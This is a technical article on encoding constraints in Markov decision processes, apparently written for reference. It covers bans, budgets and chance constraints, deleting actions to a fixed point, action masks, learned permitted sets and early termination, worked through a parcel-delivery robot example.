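# Writing a Constraint into the Transition Dynamics of a Markov Decision Process

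## Markov decision processes and the places a constraint can go

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions, in which each decision affects the immediate reward and, partly by chance, the situation the next decision is made in. The model comes from optimal control theory. Problems are usually stated as MDPs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The only aim in a standard MDP is to collect as much reward as possible, but designers often also want a constraint, such as that a robot should never do a particular thing, or should do it only rarely. A standard MDP has no separate component for constraints, so the designer has to decide where to put one. One option is the transition dynamics, the part of the model that determines what can happen next, which suits some constraints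 much better than others.

### States, actions and values

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, set out the model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They call the decision-maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action; one step later it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. Five parts make up the model, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$:

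- $S$ is the set of states.
- $A$ is the set of actions. Not every action need be available everywhere, so $A(s)$ stands for the actions open to the agent in state $s$.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities, together with the sets $A(s)$, are the transition dynamics.
- $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that transition.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by $\gamma$.

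"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that still affects the future. A constraint such as "no more than two breakages" depends on the past, and the dynamics can enforce it only if the state includes a count of breakages.

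A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability with which the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some step onward:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The value of a state under a policy, $v_\pi(s)$, is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Because the return splits into the next reward plus the discounted remainder, the value splits the same way. The result is the Bellman equation:

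$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\big]$$

The bracket holds what one particular transition is worth: its reward, plus the discounted value of the place it leads to. The inner sum averages over where the action might lead, and the outer sum averages over what the policy might pick. To get the best achievable value, $v_*$, replace the average over actions with a maximum:

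$$v_*(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, v_*(s')\big]$$

An agent that knows $v_*$ can act optimally by looking one step ahead and taking any action that reaches the maximum. It needs neither dice nor a memory of how it got there. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the point precisely: every finite MDP has a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state and is optimal whatever the starting state. (A limit on average cost can destroy this property, and the best policy may then have to randomise.)

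In practice few people solve the equation exactly, because that requires known dynamics, enough computing time and a state that is Markov. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that these conditions rarely hold together. Learning algorithms approximate the solution from experience instead. The equation is still the best guide to what a designer can alter. The maximum runs over $A(s)$, so an action missing from that set is never considered. The probabilities $P$ determine where an action leads, and $R$ determines the reward the agent gets for it.

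As in the textbook, a run that ends can count as one that goes on forever if its last state is absorbing, meaning that it leads only to itself and gives zero reward. The end of the run is then part of the transition dynamics.

### A robot with a parcel

A robot has to deliver a parcel and can take a short route for a reward of 10 or a long route for a reward of 6. With probability 0.1, the short route takes the robot across a wet floor. Crossing it harms other people in the building, but the parcel still arrives and the robot receives the full reward of 10.

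| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Short route | Delivered | 0.9 | 10 |
| Start | Short route | Wet floor | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wet floor | Continue | Delivered | 1 | 10 |
| Start | Long route | Delivered | 1 | 6 |

"Delivered" is an absorbing state. Every run reaches it within two moves, so discounting is unnecessary and $\gamma = 1$. To track the harm, the designer records a cost of 1 whenever the robot enters the wet floor, but the plain MDP does not use this cost.

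The Bellman equation then gives the short route a value of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (0 + 10) = 10$ and the long route a value of 6. Without a constraint, the robot takes the short route, and about one delivery in ten does harm.

The learning and the arithmetic are both correct. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the same gap with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. An objective that covers one aspect of the environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, so an agent pursuing it may do large damage for a tiny gain in the task. The paper suggests that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". That leaves open what a constraint is formally, and people use the word for several quite different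 things.

### Kinds of constraint

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) wrote *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* to sort these meanings, because researchers had been producing new algorithms under many formulations with little work on how the formulations relate. In each formulation, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet some condition. The survey covers seven numerical conditions and mentions a few others, but five kinds are enough for deciding where a constraint can go. Below, $c_h$ is the cost at step $h$ and $\xi$ is the limit. For the robot, a run can be a single delivery or a whole shift of them.

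- A forbidden state or action: the robot never enters the wet floor. As a condition on cost, $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c_h \le \xi] = 1$ at every step, with $\xi = 0$.
- A budget on every run: no shift ever contains more than two crossings, or $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\sum_h c_h \le \xi] = 1$ with $\xi = 2$.
- A limit on average cost: shifts contain at most two crossings on average, though a bad shift may contain five, or $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_h c_h] \le \xi$.
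- A limit on the probability of failure: the chance that a shift contains any crossing at all is at most, say, 5%.
- A rule about the order of events: the robot does not enter the road until the light is green.

A ban and a budget on every run are hard constraints because they must hold on each run that can occur. A constraint on an average is not hard, since single runs can exceed the limit. The names used in the literature do not always reflect this difference. For example, the "state constraint" of Wachi and colleagues limits the expected discounted number of visits to a set of unsafe states. It is weaker than the ban its name may suggest, unless the limit is zero.

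Average cost is also easy to confuse with the probability of failure. Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 1 on every run, and another incurs a cost of 100 on one run in a hundred and none otherwise. Both average 1 per run, but the first has a 100% chance of incurring some cost and the second has a 1% chance. If only a cost of 100 counts as failure, the ranking reverses, because the first policy never fails and the second fails on 1% of runs. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train walking and flying robots under both kinds of limit. They state that the two are not equivalent, although a suitable choice of cost can make a limit on the average imply a limit on the probability.

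The survey's argument for that implication is that the probability of at least one bad event is never more than the sum of the events' separate probabilities, which equals the expected number of bad events. So a designer who keeps the expected number of visits to unsafe states below 0.05 also keeps the chance of any visit below 5%. But this test can be stricter than necessary. If the robot enters an unsafe area on 1% of runs and spends ten steps there each time, the expected count is 0.1, so the test rejects the policy even though its chance of failure is only 1%.

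Constraints are placed on average cost mostly for convenience. Expected cost adds up over time exactly as expected reward does, so most methods for ordinary MDPs still apply. The probability that total cost exceeds a threshold does not add up this way, which makes a limit on it harder to handle. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, a 2026 paper on that problem, lists the difficulties: the set of acceptable policies is generally not convex, and a small error in the model can push probability across the threshold and make an acceptable policy unacceptable.

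Wachi and colleagues also prove that some formulations contain others. Most usefully, they show that if costs are never negative, a run stays within its budget exactly when no step costs more than the budget remaining before it. The survey concludes that a hard limit at each step, if the limit may vary, covers both bans and budgets. But the remaining budget depends on what has happened so far in the run, so the designer cannot list the limits in advance, and the state has to include the remaining budget.

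The survey's theory deals only with numerical limits, so it doesn't cover rules about order. Researchers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the logic's main operators as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The rule about the road becomes (not on the road) until (light is green). The standard "until" also requires that the light turn green at some point, which the designer may not have meant.

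The survey's advice on which kind of constraint to choose is sensible but general. The choice depends on the application, and conditions that must hold with certainty usually give more safety and less reward. The survey also considers when the constraint has to hold. Algorithms for averages and whole-run budgets typically aim for safety once learning has converged, while those for hard limits at each step typically aim for safety during training as well. This difference may matter more than the exact formula for a robot that learns in a building full of people.

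### Four places to put it

Having settled on a kind, the designer can write it in one of four places.

A constraint in the dynamics is the closest to a physical barrier. The designer removes an action from $A(s)$ or changes where it leads, so that something unwanted cannot happen or continue in the model. Textbooks do this without calling it a constraint. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans and can search, wait or recharge. When its battery is full, the action set contains only searching and waiting, because recharging "would always be foolish". Leaving out recharging is a convenience, since a competent learner would have avoided it anyway. Removing the parcel robot's short route, however, changes its behavior, because the robot would have used that route.

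A penalty in the reward leaves every action possible but lowers the reward for some of them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defends penalties for side effects in general, arguing that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid but are too rigid as a general guard. An agent should not break a vase to save a few steps, but it should break eggs when the task requires it. A penalty can prevent the first and permit the second, because a large enough task reward outweighs it. That flexibility is a defect when the constraint must always hold. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, point to the difficulty of tuning a reward to strike the "correct" trade-off between a pedestrian's life and battery efficiency.

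A side condition narrows the set of policies available to the optimiser without changing the dynamics or the reward. An MDP with side conditions on expected cost is called a constrained MDP (CMDP).

The last place for a constraint is the policy itself, or an action filter between the policy and the world that replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. Mestres and colleagues contrast filters with side conditions, noting that a filter can guarantee that the combined system is safe but does not by itself address how to find the best policy under the constraint.

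### Where the agent ends

The four places look like four different parts of a machine. Two of them can be the same part under different descriptions.

Hunt and colleagues built a filter for agents that learn from images. Each time the agent attempts an action, an object detector finds the positions of the objects that matter for safety, and a monitor, which the researchers have verified beforehand, checks the action. If the action is unsafe, the filter draws a replacement at random from the safe ones. All this happens outside the agent, they write, and "can be seen as wrapping the environment with a safety check". The learner, in other words, faces an MDP with new dynamics. If $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of safe actions in $s$, then for any unsafe action $a$

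$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{1}{|A_{\text{safe}}(s)|} \sum_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} P(s' \mid s, b)$$

and for safe actions nothing changes. The reward changes in step, since the agent collects the reward of the replacement. So is this a filter on the agent's actions or a change to the transition dynamics? It is either, depending on where one draws the line between agent and environment.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even if the agent knows how it works. By this rule, a robot's motors are usually part of its environment, and so is a filter that the policy cannot alter. But they also allow the line between agent and environment to be drawn in different places for different purposes. A driver's actions could be pedal movements, tyre torques, muscle twitches or choices of destination, and they leave the reader to decide whether there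 is any fundamental reason to prefer one.

The choice of boundary between agent and environment affects the formal analysis. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that play video games from a shrunken copy of the screen. The optimal value function depends on whether the shrinking counts as part of the game or part of the player. His smallest example has two equally likely situations, worth 1 and 0, and a learner that cannot tell them apart. A description from outside the learner keeps the two values separate, while one from inside has a single situation worth 0.5. Although the data and the learner's behaviour are the same in both descriptions, a standard theorem guarantees a result of 0.5 under one and only −0.5 under the other. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point to nearly all agents,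 though they argue for it philosophically and offer no formal proof.

The boundary between agent and environment determines whether the agent counts as obeying a constraint. For example, a parcel robot's policy might propose a forbidden short route every morning, while a filter always sends the robot the long way. If the filter is part of the agent, the agent has a perfect record, but if it is part of the environment, the agent keeps attempting a route that the environment blocks. The robot takes the same path under either description. The distinction matters in practice only when somebody removes the filter or moves the policy to a building without one.

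Redrawing the boundary between agent and environment can make a filter part of the transition dynamics, but it cannot make a penalty block a transition. A robot that receives a penalty for crossing the wet floor can still cross it, wherever we draw the boundary.

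## Removing forbidden actions and the states that lead to them

The most direct way to write a ban into the transition dynamics is to delete the forbidden actions from the sets $A(s)$, so that the agent chooses among the rest. If the ban is on an action, this may be enough. Banning a state takes more work, because the designer has to delete every action that could lead to it, and these deletions may leave another state with no actions.

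### The modified MDP

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) defines this construction in order to infer constraints from behavior. Its method finds the constraints that best explain an agent's path, such as that of a person walking around an obstacle, which requires defining how adding a constraint changes an MDP.

In their definition, a constraint is a set $C$ of state-action pairs. To forbid a state, the designer puts every pair that starts there into $C$, and to forbid an action, every pair that uses it. The modified MDP keeps the old states, probabilities and rewards, but the agent's options in each state shrink to

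$$A^C(s) = A(s) \setminus \{a : (s,a) \in C\}$$

Removing forbidden actions may leave some states with no actions, and a forbidden state never has any. Scobee and Sastry call these empty states. An agent that reaches one has no valid move, so they also forbid any action that leads to an empty state with probability 1. This can empty further states, so they repeat the step until nothing changes.

The condition "with probability 1" works when every action has a single certain outcome, which is the case it was designed for. It fails for the parcel robot. Banning the wet floor deletes "continue" and makes the wet floor an empty state, but the short route leads there with probability 0.1, so the condition doesn't remove that route. Even if a robot stranded on the wet floor earns nothing, the short route is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the robot still prefers it to the long route.

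In an appendix on random transitions, Scobee and Sastry set the probability of reaching an empty state to zero and scale up the other probabilities so that they sum to one. The short route would then lead to "Delivered" with probability $0.9/0.9 = 1$ and be worth 10. This suits their purpose because they assume the demonstrations leave out any run that broke the constraint, and they state that the real dynamics do not change. But a robot that planned with these probabilities would take the short route every time and cross the wet floor on one delivery in ten.

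### Deleting to a fixed point

For a hard constraint, the rule has to catch every outcome of non-zero probability. With that change, the construction becomes the following algorithm:

1. Delete every forbidden pair, so that $A_0(s) = A^C(s)$, and set $k = 0$.
2. Let $D_k$ be the set of states where $A_k(s)$ is empty.
3. Delete every action that could lead into $D_k$, which leaves $A_{k+1}(s) = \{a \in A_k(s) : P(D_k \mid s,a) = 0\}$.
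4. If step 3 deleted nothing, stop. Otherwise add 1 to $k$ and return to step 2.

Absorbing states also need an action. "Delivered" has a single action, "stay", because without it the algorithm would treat the end of a successful run as a dead end.

The algorithm always stops if the MDP is finite. A pass through steps 2 and 3 deletes something only if a state has become empty since the previous pass, because earlier passes have already removed the actions that lead to states that were empty before then. Each state can become empty only once, so at most $|S|$ passes delete anything, and the algorithm ends at the first pass that deletes nothing.

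One pass is enough in the original delivery example. It deletes the short route and leaves the long route, which is worth 6. Suppose the building also has a loading bay, where the robot earns 7 for collecting a second parcel. The only way out of the bay crosses the wet floor.

| Pass | States with no permitted action | Actions that the pass deletes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet floor | Short route (from Start), Leave (from Loading bay) |
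| 2 | Wet floor, Loading bay | Go to loading bay (from Start) |
| 3 | Wet floor, Loading bay | None |

After one pass, the robot could still choose between the long route, worth 6, and the loading bay, worth 7. It would go to the bay and have no permitted way out. The second pass removes the bay as an option, again leaving only the long route. The designer could instead add a permitted action at the bay, such as waiting. The robot would then collect 7 and wait forever, which satisfies the ban but does not deliver the original parcel.

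The states that still have actions at the end are exactly the viable states, those from which some policy is certain to satisfy the constraint from then on. Each remaining action leads only to states that also have remaining actions, so an agent that takes only these actions never runs out of them and never takes a forbidden one. To show that no other state is viable, consider the states with no actions left, in the order in which they lost their last one. In the earliest, every action is forbidden. In a later one, every action is either forbidden or has some chance of leading to an earlier one, from which every policy has some chance of violating the constraint. Every policy therefore has some chance of violating it from the later state too.

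A policy that is certain to obey the ban therefore never uses a deleted action. This means the algorithm deletes no more than the ban requires, and the best policy in the modified MDP is also the best policy that obeys the ban.

The proof depends only on whether a probability is zero. If the designer ignored outcomes rarer than 1 in 500, an action with a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to the wet floor would remain available. A robot that took that action once per delivery would have a 63% chance of crossing the floor at least once in 1,000 deliveries.

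### What the agent does with the actions that remain

In the modified MDP, the maximum in the Bellman equation is taken only over the remaining actions, so the reward for the short route does not appear in it. The robot therefore takes the long route however large that reward is, even if it rises from 10 to 10 million.

For the same reason, the agent has no preference about the forbidden act. The robot does not value people's safety, and it would not try to stop another robot from crossing the wet floor. If somebody restored the short route and the robot replanned, it would take that route on its next delivery.

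### Action masks

A planner can simply skip deleted actions. A neural network can't, because it has a fixed number of outputs, usually one for each action, and cannot drop some of them when the state changes. The usual solution is an action mask. The network gives each action a score $z_a$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

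*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes a mask that replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, before the softmax. If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.25. Masking one raises the other three to about 0.33 each and lowers the masked one to practically zero.

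The mask also affects learning. When an action earns a reward, the learning algorithm normally raises that action's score and lowers all the others, but it leaves a masked action's score unchanged. Huang and Ontañón prove that this update is the correct gradient for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either keeps a score as it is or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem still applies.

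A mask enforces only the sets that the designer gives it. If the designer builds it from the list of forbidden pairs alone, it performs only step 1 of the algorithm, so the robot can still end up in the loading bay.

Most experiments with masks concern actions that are impossible or pointless rather than harmful, so they measure learning more than safety. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to collect resources in a simple strategy game. With masks, the agents reached the target score of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents that were instead penalized for each invalid action could reach 40 on the smallest map, but on the larger maps they never averaged more than 1. On the largest map, a random choice selects a usable unit only about once in 300 tries, so these agents rarely found a reward to learn from.

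Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify a second reason why agents learn badly without masks. In the dungeon game Craftax, the action for going down a level works only on a staircase. An unmasked agent tries it elsewhere, gains nothing, and learns to try it less. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the action also becomes less likely on staircases that the agent has not reached yet. Its probability there fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 early in training. Masks prevent this because they stop the agent from trying the action where it would fail.

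Agents trained with a mask can perform much worse when it is removed. In Huang and Ontañón's game, the score fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest, where agents selected an invalid unit about 150 times per game. In Zabounidis and colleagues' Craftax experiments, the score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Both results are what one would expect if training never adjusts the score the network gives a masked action, since the network then gets no direct training in where that action is forbidden. Zabounidis and colleagues largely fixed the problem by also training the network to predict which actions are valid. The agent scored 43.2 when those predictions replaced the true mask. Without such training, a designer should assume that the agent needs its mask for as long as it runs.

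### Masks for continuous actions

This kind of mask requires a list of actions. *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (2026) points out that many problems in operations research have no manageable list, because each action combines many smaller choices that constrain one another. Speeds and steering angles cannot be listed either, because there are infinitely many.

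*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes three masks for continuous actions. All three require the permitted set to be convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two permitted actions is also permitted. The ray mask shrinks the full range of actions toward the centre of the permitted set until it fits inside. Suppose a robot can drive at 0 to 4 metres per second but is only permitted to drive at 0 to 2. The centre of the permitted range is 1. A choice of 3 is two thirds of the way from 1 to 4, so the mask changes it to the speed two thirds of the way from 1 to 2, about 1.67. With the generator mask, the policy chooses a point in a cube, and a linear formula maps that point into the permitted set. The distributional mask, which is closest to the discrete version, sets the probability of everything outside the permitted set to zero and scales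 up the rest.

In a task where the agent had to reach a goal behind an obstacle, the average return was −71 without a mask and between −20 and 19 with one, though results varied widely between runs. On two tasks with simulated quadrotors, the masks did no better than replacing each bad action with a random permitted one. In a walking task with six action dimensions, training with the distributional mask took about 170 times as long as training without a mask, so the researchers left that mask out of the results.

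Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, sample actions from the distributional mask more efficiently. Their method also handles permitted sets made of separate pieces, as when a robot facing a pillar may steer left or right but not straight ahead. It covers such a set with boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions.

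All of these masks require a permitted set of actions for every state. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues say specifying these sets can be a major challenge in practice, particularly when they have to guarantee safety.

### Learning the permitted set

The deletion algorithm needs the transition probabilities, but it uses them only to check which outcomes are possible. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, show that this makes the permitted set fairly cheap to learn. They mark each transition as damaging or harmless, and define $k_*(s,a)$ as the smallest damage budget with which an agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of staying within budget. It satisfies

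$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s' :\, P(s' \mid s,a) > 0} \Big[ d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') \Big]$$

where $d$ is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. This resembles the Bellman equation, except that it takes the worst possible outcome instead of the average. The long route has $k_* = 0$. The short route has $k_* = 1$, since its worst outcome is one crossing, and the 0.1 plays no part. Under a ban the budget is zero, so the permitted actions are those with $k_* = 0$, the same ones that survive deletion.

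To find this set, an agent has to see each possible transition at least once but does not have to estimate how likely it is. If no possible transition has a probability below $\mu$, then

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu} \log \frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

tries of each action in each state are enough to find them all with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The original delivery example has three states and four actions, counting "stay". With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives 89 tries.

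In 89 tries of the short route, the robot would cross the wet floor about nine times, causing the harm it is supposed to learn to avoid. Castellano and colleagues assume that the learner can sample transitions at will, which is reasonable in a simulator but not in a building full of people. The designer also has to know $\mu$. If another route had a 1-in-1,000 chance of crossing the wet floor, the robot would have a 91% chance of never crossing it in 89 tries, and it would then count the route as safe.

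*Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues, 2019) splits the problem into two MDPs. In the reconnaissance MDP, the agent ignores reward and looks for the least dangerous policy. An action's "threat" is the expected future danger of taking it and then following that policy. In the planning MDP, the agent maximises reward using only actions whose threat is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it takes the least threatening one. The permitted set does not depend on the reward, so the designer can reuse it when the task changes.

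This method limits average danger, so it enforces a hard constraint only if the limit is zero. For any other limit $c$, the threshold must be lower than $c$, because the agent may depart from the cautious policy at every step and the extra danger adds up. Maeda and colleagues prove that a threshold of $c/(1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{T-1})$ is low enough, where $T$ is the length of a run and $\beta$ discounts later danger. This threshold can be lower than necessary. If a run has two steps and $\beta$ is close to 1, a limit of 0.1 gives a threshold of about 0.05. The short route has a threat of about 0.1, so the method rejects it, even though a robot that always took it would stay within the limit.

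In a simulated driving task, their agent earned a reward of 1,439 and never crashed, while an agent trained on reward alone earned 1,432 and crashed on 5% of runs. The proof did not strictly cover their agent, because a neural network estimated the threats and the cautious policy was hand-picked and might not have been safe.

### How the construction fails

Sometimes no viable start state exists. If the long route also had a 1-in-1,000 chance of crossing the wet floor, the algorithm would delete both routes and leave the robot with no allowed action at the start. An exact planner would report that no policy satisfies the ban, but a mask can hide the problem. When every score becomes $-10^8$, the softmax gives each forbidden action the same probability, and the robot picks one at random. The designer should therefore check for states with no allowed actions before training begins. To fix the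 problem, the designer can either add a safe action, such as staying put for a reward of 0, or replace the ban with a limit on the probability of a crossing.

An overcautious set is harder to notice, since it lowers reward but never produces a violation. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) used masks to keep agents close to human rules of thumb, such as never ordering more than twice the last period's demand. Some masks helped a great deal. In one problem, the agent could switch equipment off only a limited number of times, and it never learned to manage the load without a mask. But overly restrictive masks kept agents from finding better solutions than the rule. To detect this, a designer can compare the best reward in simulation with and without the deletions. For the parcel robot,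 the ban lowers the best reward from 10 to 6. If the drop is larger than expected, some of the deletions may be unnecessary.

A forbidden outcome may also remain reachable through an action that nobody listed. Suppose the designer bans the short route by name instead of banning the wet floor, and somebody later adds a route through the kitchen that is worth 8 and sometimes crosses the same floor. Once the robot learns the reward, it will switch to the new route, because 8 is more than 6 and its model has no penalty for entering the wet floor. Banning the state prevents this mistake because the algorithm then finds the dangerous actions itself, but it can only find transitions that are in the model. The designer should keep recording a cost whenever the robot enters the wet floor, even if the model makes that impossible, because a single recorded cost shows that the model is wrong.

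## Ending the episode when the constraint is broken

When every available action carries some risk, deleting the risky actions leaves the agent with none. The designer can instead keep all the actions and change what follows a violation. Every transition that breaks the constraint then leads to an absorbing state, which ends the run, or episode. The agent receives a termination reward $r_e$ and nothing afterwards.

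For the parcel robot, the designer redirects the transition from Start to the wet floor to a new absorbing state, "Stopped". In the building, a sensor might switch the robot off as soon as it touches the wet floor. The short route is then worth

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times r_e = 9 + 0.1\,r_e$$

With $r_e = 0$, this is 9, the same as for a robot stranded on the wet floor, so the robot still takes the short route. It does harm as often as before, and when it does, the parcel no longer arrives. The robot switches routes only if $r_e$ is below −30.

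This threshold depends on numbers the designer may not know, whereas deleting the short route works whatever they are. If the short route crosses the wet floor with probability $p$, the threshold is $10 - 4/p$, so the termination reward has to be lower when the harm is rarer. The threshold is −390 for a chance of 1 in 100 and −3,990 for 1 in 1,000. It also depends on how much the short route earns. If the route earned 10 million, $r_e$ would have to be below about −90 million.

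Termination guarantees, whatever the rewards, that no run contains more than one violation. This is of little use when a run is a single delivery, but more so when a run is a whole shift and the robot actually stops after a violation.

Termination can also make breaking the constraint the better choice. Suppose the short route is closed, the long route drains so much battery that it is worth −6, and the robot can step onto the wet floor at any time. With $r_e = 0$, stepping onto the wet floor is worth more than delivering the parcel, so the robot steps onto it. The designer has to set $r_e$ below −6 or ensure that continuing is never worth less than stopping.

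### The early-terminated MDP

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turned this practice into a general construction. They start from a constrained MDP with runs of a fixed length $H$, deterministic transitions $T(s,a)$ and a limit $C$ on the expected total cost. To this they add an absorbing state $s_e$ and a running total of the cost so far, $b$. The new transition function and reward are

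$$T'(s,b,a) = \begin{cases} T(s,a) & \text{if } b \le C \\ s_e & \text{if } b > C \end{cases} \qquad r'(s,b,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } b \le C \\ r_e & \text{if } b > C \end{cases}$$

Taken literally, the second formula pays $r_e$ again on every step after the violation, but the proof and the algorithm pay it once.

The running total is in the state so that the dynamics stay Markov, but Sun and colleagues consider only policies that ignore it. This restriction matters because *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that ordinary policies are not enough when a limit must hold throughout every run, and that an optimal policy then needs an augmented state.

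They prove in Proposition 1 that if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy in the early-terminated MDP is also the best policy in the original problem. A policy that stays within the limit never triggers a termination, so its run and reward are the same in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit collects some reward up to that point and then $r_e$. Since the reward before the violation is bounded, a low enough $r_e$ makes every such policy worse than the best one that stays within the limit. If no step's reward exceeds $r_{\max} \ge 0$ and the best policy within the limit has value $V^*$, any $r_e$ below $V^* - H r_{\max}$ is low enough.

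With random transitions, this bound is no longer enough, because a policy may break the limit on only a few runs and so rarely receive $r_e$. Some value of $r_e$ still works in a finite MDP that has a policy that never breaks the limit. Such an MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so those that can break the limit have a smallest probability of doing so, and the designer can set $r_e$ low enough for that probability. But this is again the threshold $10 - 4/p$, and finding it requires knowing $p$.

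A more basic mismatch is that the constrained MDP Sun and colleagues start from limits the average cost over runs, while their construction ends any single run that exceeds the limit. Their proof implicitly uses the per-run limit, since it defines the acceptable policies by the total cost of a run.

The two conditions coincide in two common cases. If the start state, the transitions and the policy are all deterministic, there is only one possible run, so its cost equals the average cost. If the limit is zero and costs are never negative, the average can be zero only if a run has zero cost with probability 1.

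In other cases the two problems can have different solutions, even without randomness in the world. Suppose the short route always crosses the wet floor, still gives a reward of 10, and the limit is 0.5 crossings per delivery on average. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its route gets an average reward of 8 and meets the limit exactly. In the early-terminated MDP, the same robot goes over the limit on half its runs, and with a low enough $r_e$ the best it can do is take the long route every time, for a reward of 6. Termination therefore suits a designer who wants a hard constraint, but it sacrifices reward unnecessarily if the designer only wants to limit the average.

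### What stopping early saves, and what it costs

Sun and colleagues argue that stopping should speed up learning because runs are shorter and the agent has fewer states to learn about. They make the second reason precise for the case where the agent incurs cost only when it enters a set of forbidden states $S_c$ that it cannot leave. Termination merges all these states into the single state $s_e$.

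Their measure is regret, the total reward a learner gives up, compared with the best policy, while it is learning. For deterministic MDPs, a known result puts the worst-case regret of the best possible algorithm at $2H|S||A|$, so it grows in proportion to the number of states. Corollary 1 follows by comparing the counts. Some algorithm for the early-terminated MDP has a worst-case regret $W_{ET}$ such that, for any algorithm on the original problem, the worst-case regret $W_c$ satisfies

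$$\frac{W_c}{W_{ET}} \ge \frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

If 500 of 1,000 states are forbidden, the ratio is about 2. With three states and one forbidden, as in the delivery example, it is 1, so there is no gain. The bound for the original problem comes from a case where the constraint is so loose that every policy meets it. The ratio therefore compares the worst cases of two different problems and can't be used to predict the speed-up on any particular task.

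Stopping early also reduces how much of the environment an agent explores, a problem Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. They let an agent move at random through a square maze with strips of lava. The agent wandered widely when the lava had no effect, but rarely got far from the start when touching it ended the run. A learner that stays near the start has little data about most of the maze, including the part with the goal.

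Their remedy is a small recurrent network that summarises the last few steps and passes the summary to the policy and the value estimate. They added it to TD3, a standard learning algorithm. In the maze, the agent needs to know only its current position, so they attribute the benefit to better generalisation from familiar places to new ones rather than to memory. In line with this, the network helped much more when every run began at the centre than when runs began at random places.

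The maze was 16 units wide and a run lasted 32 steps. The agent earned 30 for each step at the goal and −0.1 for every other step, and touching lava ended the run with $r_e = -10$. The table gives the number of successes out of ten. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are algorithms built for constrained MDPs.

| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 1 |
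| Early termination with the recurrent network | 10 | 8 |

An agent that never finds the goal collects −3.2 over a full run, so if $r_e$ were 0 instead of −10, it would do better to walk into the lava at once.

Sun and colleagues tested simulated walking robots without the usual bonus for staying upright. TD3, with or without the recurrent network, learned to walk only if falling ended the episode. This is the easy case for termination, because falling also stops a robot from moving forward, so the best policy would avoid it anyway.

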